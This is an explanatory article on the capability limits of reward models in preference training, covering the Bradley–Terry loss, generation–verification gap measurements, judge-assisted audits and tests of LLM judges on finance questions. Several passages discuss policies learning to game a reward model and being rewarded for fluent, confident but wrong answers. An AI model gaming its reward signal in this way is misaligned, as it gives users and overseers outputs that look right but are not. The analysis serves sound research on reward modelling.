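# Can reward models evaluate what they do not understand? Capability limits of reward models in preference training

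## Reward models and the argument that they cannot judge what they do not understand

Preference training improves a language model by rewarding the answers people prefer. Nobody can read every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. They then adjust the first model, the policy, until its answers score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

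Preference training works only as far as the reward model can tell better answers from worse ones. The reward model is usually the same kind of language model as the policy, so critics argue that it has the same gaps and cannot reliably reward a sound proof or a good joke if neither model understands proofs or jokes. Jokes are a favourite example because they have no answer key. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4.1's score was the only reward for each joke that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote.

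### From comparisons to a score

Training needs a loss function, a quantity to minimize, but nobody can write one for "what people want from an answer". Training therefore uses comparisons between answers instead, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, picked one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons, in weekly batches.

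The builders then take a language model that already follows instructions and remove its last layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They replace it with a small "head" that outputs a single number. The rest of the network stays, so the model can still use what it learned in earlier training when it turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a score $r(x,y)$.

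To fit the score, builders use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

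and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose someone asks why ice floats. Answer A explains that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than water. Answer B wrongly attributes it to air trapped in the ice. The annotator picks A. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. In both cases training pushes A's score up and B's down, but about four and a half times as strongly in the second case. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5.

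In this formula, only the annotator's choice connects the score to the world. If the annotator had found the trapped air more convincing, the same arithmetic would have raised B's score. The single scale is also a simplification. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that real preferences break its assumptions because they change over time, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions. For example, if a joke delights one reader and bores another, a single score cannot represent both reactions.

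Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting policy. In the ideal case the result has a simple form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write as

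$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives an answer, $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. In the ice example, where one answer leads by 1.5 points, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies that answer's probability relative to its rival's by 4.5. With $\beta = 3$, the factor is 90. The same happens if the wrong answer leads, so a modest scoring error can change behaviour a lot. As the policy changes, its answers also become less like the ones annotators compared, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly. Meta therefore collected fresh comparisons on the latest policy before each new round.

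Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known complaint about reward models in an August 2024 post, which Willison (2024) reproduces. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to the kinds of answer that raters seem to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem, and he argued that a policy soon learns to game it. He contrasted this kind of reward with the one used for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which trained on games won and lost. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back* reports his description of a version of AlphaGo built on human feedback. People would have compared pairs of board positions about 100,000 times, choosing the one they preferred, and AlphaGo would then have trained towards a model of their preferences.

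Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. That claim is now dated, since training on automatically checkable answers has become a standard stage for mathematics and code. But some of his examples of tasks without an objective reward, such as summarising an article and telling a joke, still lack one. His objection is to the training target, and it would hold however capable the reward model was, because even a perfect one would still be predicting what raters like. The argument about capability is separate and depends on what kind of model does the scoring.

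### Scalar reward models, generative reward models and judges

A trained scalar reward model is a language model with a scoring head that outputs one number and no explanation. Some developers train related models on labels of correctness instead of preference, to score either the final outcome or each step of the reasoning. A generative reward model is trained to write an assessment and then give a verdict. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted with grading instructions, usually with no further training on human preferences. The terms overlap in practice (the RLHF Book treats generative reward models and LLM judges under one heading), but the difference matters here because a prompted judge has not learned from human labels for the task.

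The RLHF Book reports that prompted judges score below trained reward models on the usual tests. The results in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that in most of its tasks requires the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four, are more mixed. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork series led with an average of 84.1, against 79.5 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge. Gemini was well ahead in mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6, but well behind at spotting answers that stray from the question, 80.5 to 98.4. Training on labels seems to have helped the small model most where it had to learn what counts as a good reply, and not to have closed the gap where it had to know mathematics.

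### Why the reward model comes from the policy's own family

Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. It reasoned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. For example, a reward model with no information about a minor treaty cannot tell a policy's true account of it from a made-up one.

There are also practical reasons to choose a reward model from the policy's own family. PPO is awkward to run when the policy and reward model split text into tokens differently, as language models often do. *RewardBench 2* used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. Reward models that started from the policy's own lineage and had suitable training prompts raised its average across nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60, which is about the level of the best comparable model. Reward models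 with a different starting point often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top scores on the benchmark. These results are weaker support for staying within a family than they seem, because the experiment included no reward model from a separate family. All 17 shared the policy's tokenizer, and the mismatch that the paper describes is between Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

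Some developers let the policy score itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's own report, describes training separate experts for mathematics, code and other domains against reward models tailored to each. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026) reports that the policy itself acts as the generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and that training improves its writing and its judging together. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 says about training platforms* gives the same account.

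Meta's reasoning addresses the risk that a reward model lacks knowledge the policy has. It doesn't address knowledge that both models lack, which is where the critics' argument begins.

### The argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A reward model's knowledge of a subject comes mostly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Preference labels add little to it.
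2. The policy and the reward model share that pretraining, so they lack the same things.
3. Where a reward model cannot tell right from wrong, it rewards what looks right: fluent, confident, well-formatted answers.
4. Training against those scores strengthens the look, and correctness does not improve with it.

If all four hold, preference training cannot reliably make a model better at anything its family does not already understand, and may make it worse in a way that is hard to notice.

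The first premise has decent support. On the mathematics part of *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at mathematics, beat reward models built on Llama models of 70 billion parameters, and neither of the two sets of preference data showed a clear advantage. But training after pretraining also matters. Reward models built on Tulu 3 8B and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored differently even though they share a base model, so "mostly from pretraining" should be "mostly from training before the preference labels".

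Christian and colleagues tested how far preference labels can overwrite what a reward model inherits from the model it is built on. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data, then looked at which words each one scored highest as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based reward models tended to favour words of achievement and independence, and the Gemma-based ones words of love and fellowship. The gap was widest at the start of training, and bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models from a third family, Qwen, were still not close to either after that many. The study measured leanings in value, not whether reward models inherit mistakes of fact or calculation, which might be easier or harder to train away.

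The argument assumes that the reward model and the model it judges share pretraining, which is common practice but not a requirement. In the GPT-4.1 joke experiment, the writer and judge came from different companies. Even so, most large models learn from much the same public text, so models from different families may still share gaps, and whether they do has to be measured.

The premise that reward models favour answers that look good is often assumed without being tested. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), for example, calls it widely recognised that reward models give higher rewards to polished and confident answers even when they are wrong, and builds a formal model on that assumption. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) did examine what reward models do when the right score requires knowledge they lack, and found that they "hallucinate" scores. As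 inputs grew more unfamiliar, the predictions moved towards the rewards given to unfamiliar examples in the reward model's own training data. So a reward model that lacks knowledge does not have to favour polished answers. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly carried low rewards, it should give low scores to what it does not know, which is a much safer failure. The premise is therefore true of some reward models, depending on how people built them.

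*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers substance to style, indirectly supports the last premise, that training passes the bias on to the policy. Policies trained with PPO on the same data and settings were less biased towards style when their reward models had done better on the benchmark's hard comparisons. This is a correlation across reward models, and it also suggests that a reward model without the bias does not pass one on.

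### Three replies

The oldest reply is that judging is easier than producing. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. On this view, a reward model can share the policy's limits as a writer and still be a useful critic. Researchers call the difference between the two abilities the generation–verification gap. The blogger kalomaze gives a small demonstration in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, using a scoring head that consists of one linear projection from one layer of Qwen3-8B. The head learned a usable preference score, and in principle it can reward a behaviour that the model never shows unprompted. The network evidently already contained the information needed to recognise that behaviour. But the behaviour was a general disposition, which is much easier to recognise than a subtle error in a proof.

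Others answer that the people who label the comparisons supply the knowledge the model lacks. Meta found that its reward models were still gaining accuracy as the number of comparisons grew, and had not plateaued. Its helpfulness reward model also agreed with Meta's annotators on 63.2% of held-out comparisons, against 58.6% for GPT-4, a capable model in 2023, as a prompted judge. The labels had taught the reward model something that GPT-4's general ability did not provide.

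Preference labels can teach a reward model only a limited amount. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the choices in 1.4 million comparisons come to under 180 kilobytes, and ratings of how strong each preference was would roughly triple that. This is too little to teach a model mathematics from scratch. But labels can indicate which of the distinctions a pretrained model already draws matter to people, and a few hundred kilobytes may be plenty for that. Labels are also least informative when the two answers are close in quality. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better" but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The annotators also agreed less with each other on the close pairs.

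The remaining reply is that the knowledge does come from pretraining, but a quick score fails to use it. A judge will catch errors that it missed at first if it reasons before giving a verdict, works from written criteria, compares answers side by side, or has several of its verdicts averaged. This fits what the RLHF Book calls the elicitation view of post-training, on which most of a model's potential is already in the base model and the later stages extract it. People who hold this view can accept the premise about pretraining and still reject the conclusion, because a reward model that seems unable to tell right from wrong may only have been asked poorly. The reply fails when the base model lacks the relevant knowledge.

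### What "understand" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which people use in at least four senses:

- a model can solve the problem, producing a right answer when it has only the question;
- it can check a solution, finding out whether an answer that somebody else proposes is right;
- it can recognise quality after seeing labels, sorting new answers correctly once it has trained on examples that people sorted;
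- it can predict an audience's reaction, forecasting what certain people will choose or laugh at, whether or not they have good reasons.

People can often judge work they could not produce. A comedy producer may write nothing funny and still know which sketch an audience will like, and a proofreader can find a wrong sum in a tax return without being able to fill one in. The critics' argument requires that models fail both to check answers and to learn from labels, but the evidence people offer is often only that models fail to solve the task. For example, they conclude that models cannot judge jokes because models write bad ones, an inference that needs separate evidence.

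The Bradley–Terry loss directly trains only one of the four, the prediction of a reaction. In mathematics this is a poor substitute for judging correctness, since an annotator in a hurry may prefer a wrong proof that reads well. The reaction to a joke is a large part of what makes it good, arguably most of it, so the "vibe check" that Karpathy complained of is closer to the real objective for jokes than for proofs. The difficulties with jokes are that someone must decide whose reaction counts, and that the model may be unable to predict it.

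### A weak reward model and one with the same faults

The argument also tends to conflate the claim that the reward model makes too many mistakes to be useful with the claim that it errs in the same places as the policy, though either can be true without the other.

Weakness shows up in two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones gives a useful signal. A judge that accepts 80% of both gives none, however generous it looks. (A scalar reward model accepts or rejects nothing until somebody sets a threshold, so tests of scalar models usually report the share of pairs that they put in the right order.)

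A reward model's true-positive and false-positive rates don't show where its mistakes fall. Suppose two judges each grade many attempts at each of 100 questions, and both have a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The first makes its mistakes at random, so on every question right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, and training slowly improves the policy. The second grades 80 questions perfectly, but on the other 20 it accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one. If right and wrong attempts are equally common on every question, it has the same two rates as the first judge. But the more the policy trains on those 20 questions, the more strongly it learns to give wrong answers.

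The problem is worse if the policy already tended to give the wrong answer to those same 20 questions, because it then produces the error often and the reward model rewards it each time. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of question or answer on which the policy and reward model err in the same way more often than chance predicts.

Weakness and a shared blind spot need different fixes. A larger reward model from the same family, or one trained on more labels, may well fix weakness without removing a shared blind spot. The obvious thing to try for a shared blind spot is a reward model with different faults, which might help even if it were no more accurate overall.

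## What mathematical analysis says about judging and producing answers

Training a reward model and then using it to train the policy usually produces a better policy than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that leaves the reward model out. DPO trains the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its weaker results seem to conflict with information theory. Whatever a reward model has learned about people's preferences came from the comparisons or the base model, and the policy has access to both. The answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgements either. By the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can never add information to it, using a reward model can only lose information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines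 why two-stage training still does better, and its explanation depends on judging answers being easier than producing them.

### Why the detour through a reward model helps

Under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves. Every policy contains an implicit scorer, which adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the tokens of an answer:

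$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Leaving aside the penalty for straying from the starting policy, DPO fits this implicit score to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Two-stage training fits a separate score $r$ with the same loss, then searches for the policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The logarithm of those probabilities is $r$ plus a constant that cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. So both methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of scores and both searches find their best fit. The first condition roughly holds in practice, because a reward model is usually a policy's network with a different last layer. Training never finds the exact best fit with either method.

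In the experiments, however, the two-stage policies did better. The task was to summarise forum posts, and the policies were Pythia models, an open series built for research, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both routes used the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss, so only the training answers differed. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the finished policies' summaries with human-written ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, it preferred the directly trained policy's summaries over the human-written ones 49.7% of the time and the two-stage policy's 56.1%. At 2.8 billion, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%. A second pass over the human data raised the smaller directly trained policy only to 52.2%.

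The paper's explanation is that a good scorer is a simpler thing to learn than a good writer. A scorer looks at a finished summary. A writer has to choose each word in view of everything that could follow it, and for the ideal policy the value of adding token $a$ to a partial answer $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)},$$

a sum over every possible continuation. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the comparisons, while a reward model only has to learn $r$. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones, so the same comparisons can determine $r$ well and $Q$ badly. Reinforcement learning then does the computation that leads from one to the other. In effect it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, a much smaller set than all policies. The paper proves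 that two-stage training gives the same result as fitting the policy directly within that smaller set, provided that reinforcement learning can reach the optimum.

It also considers five rival explanations. One is that fresh answers from the policy are valuable in themselves, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they add no new information about human preferences. A second is that DPO controls drift from the starting policy less well. This may contribute, but two-stage training kept its advantage when both methods used the same penalty. A third is that extra answers make the optimum easier to find even when they are redundant. More of them should then help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. A fourth is that reward models benefit more from varied data. But when a single policy wrote all the answers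 and GPT-4o labelled them, a round of two-stage training still raised a directly trained policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

The remaining rival explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, was not ruled out. Reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than the policies' implicit scores did, and they were better at picking the best summary from a large batch. The paper looks for the cause of this advantage rather than rejecting it, and a simpler target would be one such cause.

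The advantage disappeared in two tests, which supports the explanation. When summaries could be only two words long, which leaves a writer hardly anything to plan, a round of two-stage training moved a directly trained policy only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many of their words appear, in order, in a human-written summary that the policy never sees. To judge well by that standard, a model would have to know the hidden text, and a model that knew it could write it out. Two-stage training took the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of direct training reached 0.358. The explanation also fits the finding that much smaller reward models chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as one of the policy's own size.

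The evidence comes from small models on one kind of task, with GPT-4o judging the answers instead of people. The ROUGE-L test still matters for the critics' argument, because judging an answer there takes the same knowledge as producing one, and the reward model added nothing. The explanation also gives the critics some support in other cases. Whatever annotators consistently prefer is easy to learn, so if they reward fluency more consistently than correctness, fluency is the simpler function and a reward model should learn it first.

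### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the generation–verification gap into something that can have a number. Let $f$ be the policy, $g$ the judge, and $J(f)$ the average true quality of the policy's answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's scores give each answer a weight $w$, for instance 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Reweighting produces a new distribution of answers,

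$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(g(x,y)\big),$$

and the gap is the improvement that results:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

If a policy answers a question correctly half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts the judge keeps 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Accuracy among the kept answers is 80%, up from 50%, so the gap is 30 points. On any one question, the gap is positive exactly when the judge's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate. A relative version divides the gap by the room for improvement (here, 30 out of 50), because a policy that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its judge is.

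This is stricter than comparing a model's scores as a writer with its scores as a judge. A judge may do well on a general test of finding errors and still have no gap with a particular policy if it misses the errors that policy makes.

Song and colleagues mostly had models judge their own answers. They used base models (before any instruction training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampled 128 answers to each question and collected one verdict per answer. The results for four sizes of Qwen-2 show the pattern. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the gap in points.

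| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 26.2 (+0.2) | 48.8 (+1.3) | 76.4 (+2.4) | 81.7 (+2.5) |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 6.5 (−0.1) | 13.9 (0.0) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 41.5 (+0.3) |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 0.7 (−0.1) | 0.6 (0.0) | 2.1 (−0.1) | 8.8 (+17.0) |

In arithmetic, the smallest models gained almost nothing from their own verdicts. Larger ones gained a few points, which for the 72-billion-parameter model was about a fifth of the distance to a perfect score. Measured as a share of that distance, the gain grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. This trend held for base models. Among instruction-trained models, the usual starting point for a reward model, it held for Llama 2 but not for Qwen. Predicting a reward model's potential from its size is therefore risky.

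How the model gave its verdict also mattered. Filtering lowered Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy on arithmetic by 5.6 points when the model judged answers by the probability it gave to the single word "Correct", but raised it by 1.8 points when the model wrote a short justification first. Different ways of asking for a verdict also caught different errors. Qwen-2 7B gained 5.5 points by keeping only the answers that passed three kinds of check, compared with 4.7 points for the best single check. These results give some support to the reply that a quick score leaves knowledge unused, although the gains are modest.

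When one model wrote the answers and another judged them, the gap was larger for more capable judges and smaller for more capable writers, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. A weaker judge sometimes did not help a stronger writer.

The gap also fell close to zero within two or three rounds when a model trained on the answers it had accepted. The model's answers became less varied, and it grew less likely to find the right answer at least once in a large number of attempts. Qwen-1.5 7B did not lose variety in this way when its answers were filtered using true labels. It did lose variety when Qwen-1.5 72B, a much larger model from the same family, judged its answers, because on some questions the 7B model settled on a wrong answer that the 72B model accepted. The experiment shows a blind spot in the larger model but leaves open whether the smaller one shares it, because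 it didn't test whether their errors coincided more often than chance predicts.

### A Sudoku grid, a fact and a joke

A completed 4×4 Sudoku is correct if each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 4 once and the digits printed in the puzzle are unchanged. A short program can check this instantly. Solving is harder. As far as anyone knows, the work of solving the general version of the puzzle grows very rapidly with the size of the grid, while the work of checking grows slowly. Sudoku should therefore show the largest gap between judging and producing answers, and it did for Qwen-2 72B, where filtering roughly tripled accuracy to about 26%.

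But most models could not use their own checks to improve. Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, while Llama 3 70B lost 0.8. Complexity theory describes how the work grows for an ideal procedure, and a language model that makes mistakes in twelve simple checks doesn't follow one. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that pretraining text contains many worked checks of arithmetic but few of Sudoku grids. If they are right, even a model's ability to check depends on what its pretraining covered, as the critics say.

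A judge can't check a recalled fact by working through steps. If someone asks when a small town's railway station opened and the policy answers 1874, a judge that remembers the date can compare it, but one that doesn't can only reject impossible answers, such as a date before railways were invented. This fits the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions, where even models that answered 40% of the questions correctly could not improve by filtering. The result is less secure than it looks, because for factual questions the study reports only the one-word method of judging, which was also the erratic one in arithmetic. People often recognise a name they could not recall, and a judge that reasoned first might sometimes do the same. A judge that can look the date up avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on its own memory.

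For jokes, the gap is undefined until someone specifies what true quality is. One could choose an audience and define quality as the share of its members who laugh. Measuring the gap would then require telling people jokes, since no known procedure computes their laughter from the text. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* implies that whether a reward model helps would depend on how complicated the audience's taste is, which the mathematics can't establish. If a few learnable features explain most of the laughter, jokes are like summaries, and a reward model that writes poor jokes can still improve the policy. If laughter depends on details as particular as the hidden text in the ROUGE-L test, the reward model can't improve the policy.

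### What a judge can save in an audit

A developer who trains against a reward model also needs to know whether the answers are really improving. Expert labels are expensive and verdicts from a judge are cheap, so it is tempting to use a few labels to correct the bias in a great many verdicts. Write $s$ for the true score of an answer (1 or 0) and $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's. With $N$ verdicts on unlabelled answers, and $n$ further answers that have both a verdict and a label, the basic corrected estimate is

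$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict, and the second removes its bias. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the truth. With unlimited verdicts, $n$ labels then give an estimate as precise as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdict and truth.

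Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than this with right-or-wrong scores. They also considered the case people care about most, where the judge is correct at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. They showed that $\rho^2$ is then at most one half, so debiasing cannot cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

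The formal proof searches all combinations of true-positive and false-positive rates that satisfy the condition and finds where the correlation peaks. The idea behind it is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a model gets 90 answers in 100 right. Measuring its accuracy amounts to finding its 10 errors, but a judge that is no more accurate makes at least 10 mistakes of its own. At best these are all false alarms, so that it flags 20 answers and only half of them are wrong. The judge then accepts 80% of all answers, every one of them correct. The covariance of verdict and truth is $0.80 - 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.08$, the variances are 0.09 and 0.16, and

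$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.08^2}{0.09 \times 0.16} \approx 0.44.$$

A thousand labels do the work of 1,800. In general the best factor is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches two only as the model approaches perfection. Other judges with 90% agreement do worse:

| The judge's 10 mistakes in 100 | 1,000 labels do the work of | Accuracy of the answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 right answers | 1,800 | 100% |
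| Rejects 5 right answers, accepts 5 wrong ones | about 1,250 | 94.4% |
| Accepts 10 wrong answers | 1,000 | 90% |

The last judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time but is worthless because it accepts everything, so a high agreement rate on its own is poor evidence that a judge is useful. The right-hand column shows that a judge that cannot halve the effort of an audit may still be an excellent filter for training. This is possible because the theorem limits how much effort anyone can save when checking whether training has worked, which is separate from how well training works.

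The same calculation applies to auditing the reward model itself, with each of its choices between two answers treated as an answer to mark. Estimating an accuracy of about 90% with a standard error of one percentage point requires experts to label 900 pairs. Adding a second model that is no more accurate than the reward model as a judge could reduce that to 500 at best.

In practice the savings were usually smaller than the bound. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge used its own answers as the answer key. The savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the factor never reached two with GPT-4 as the judge. Letting a judge express its confidence helped somewhat, and the factor then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5% less accurate than itself.

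A judge's errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer two-option questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and also on some further questions. The judge marks each of those further right answers wrong, so the most accurate model ranks last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, provided the answer key, the order of the ten leading models changed a great deal. An artificial judge that was only 60% accurate but erred at random preserved the order almost perfectly. Systematic errors therefore distorted the ranking more than a higher rate of random errors did, and a reward model with systematic errors would penalise a policy for becoming more accurate than the reward model.

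The theorem's most important assumption is the one about accuracy. It is natural when testing the newest model, but it fails wherever checking is easier than answering. If the judge in the example above made only 2 mistakes, both false alarms, a thousand labels would be as useful as 5,400 without the judge. The theorem also assumes that auditors draw answers at random and want an unbiased estimate. When Dorner and colleagues sampled separately within MMLU's 57 subjects, the factor still rarely exceeded two. An auditor who tolerates some bias can use fewer labels, but then has to trust the judge on the very point being tested.

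### Accurate scores can still teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy at ordering pairs of answers is not enough to predict how well a policy will learn. The speed of learning depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not measure. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over answers that the current policy is likely to write.

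Suppose a policy has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's internal preference for an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the reward model scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.49, this product is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ for the good answer. If it scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the product is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, forty times as large, even though both reward models rank the answers with perfect accuracy.

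Razin and colleagues show that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The hard part of the proof was ruling out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration. They did this by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective shrink along with the gradient.

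A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that orders almost every pair of answers wrongly. For example, the inaccurate model could give one excellent answer a very high score and put all the others in the wrong order. With a million possible answers, it would order only two in every million pairs correctly, but the policy would still learn the excellent answer. Nobody would build such a reward model on purpose, but the example shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a reward model trains a policy.

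The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. If a reward model separates poor answers from middling ones but gives all good answers nearly the same score, a weak policy will improve quickly while a strong one will hardly improve. This may partly explain why the benchmark scores in *RewardBench 2* predicted so little about training when the reward model and the policy started from different models.

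The slow-learning theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The comparisons between reward models and between policies make a much less realistic assumption, that the policy stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so learning about one answer teaches it nothing about similar ones. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters still agreed with the theory. In some, a policy learned better from a reward model than from the true reward because the reward model spread its scores more widely. A wider spread helps only if the training method uses the size of the scores. The summarisation experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained the policy only on which answer ranked higher, so reward variance cannot explain the advantage there.

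When a reward model lacks knowledge, low variance in its scores may even protect the policy. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples* found that scores drift towards a common value as inputs become unfamiliar, and a policy that receives nearly the same score for every answer learns little, right or wrong. The risk is greater when a reward model gives widely different scores based on a feature such as confident phrasing, because the policy will learn that feature quickly.

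## Tests of judges on questions with a correct answer

Only experiments can show whether a language model can grade answers to a question it would itself get wrong. Questions with a known right answer suit these experiments best, because experts can check the model's grades as well as the answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind.

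### Grading questions that the judge got wrong

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April affects a firm's accounts to 31 December. The firm pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct treatment spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. The expense for the nine months to 31 December is therefore $7,875, of which the firm still owes $4,875. A fluent answer that gave the $3,000 payment as the expense would look correct to anyone who didn't know the rule.

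Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, bringing the total to 200. Six models answered each question, producing 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer, rejecting it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the remaining answers. Each model reasoned before giving a verdict, and its final grade was the majority verdict from five attempts.

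The study measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the judge's verdicts were independent of the experts'. If the experts accept half the answers and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time, $p_e$ is 50% and kappa is 0.6. A judge that accepts every answer has a kappa of zero, however many of the answers are right.

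The table gives kappa for grading one answer at a time. The judge graded with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with an expert's answer as the reference.

| Judge | Judge answered correctly: no reference | Own | Expert's | Judge answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
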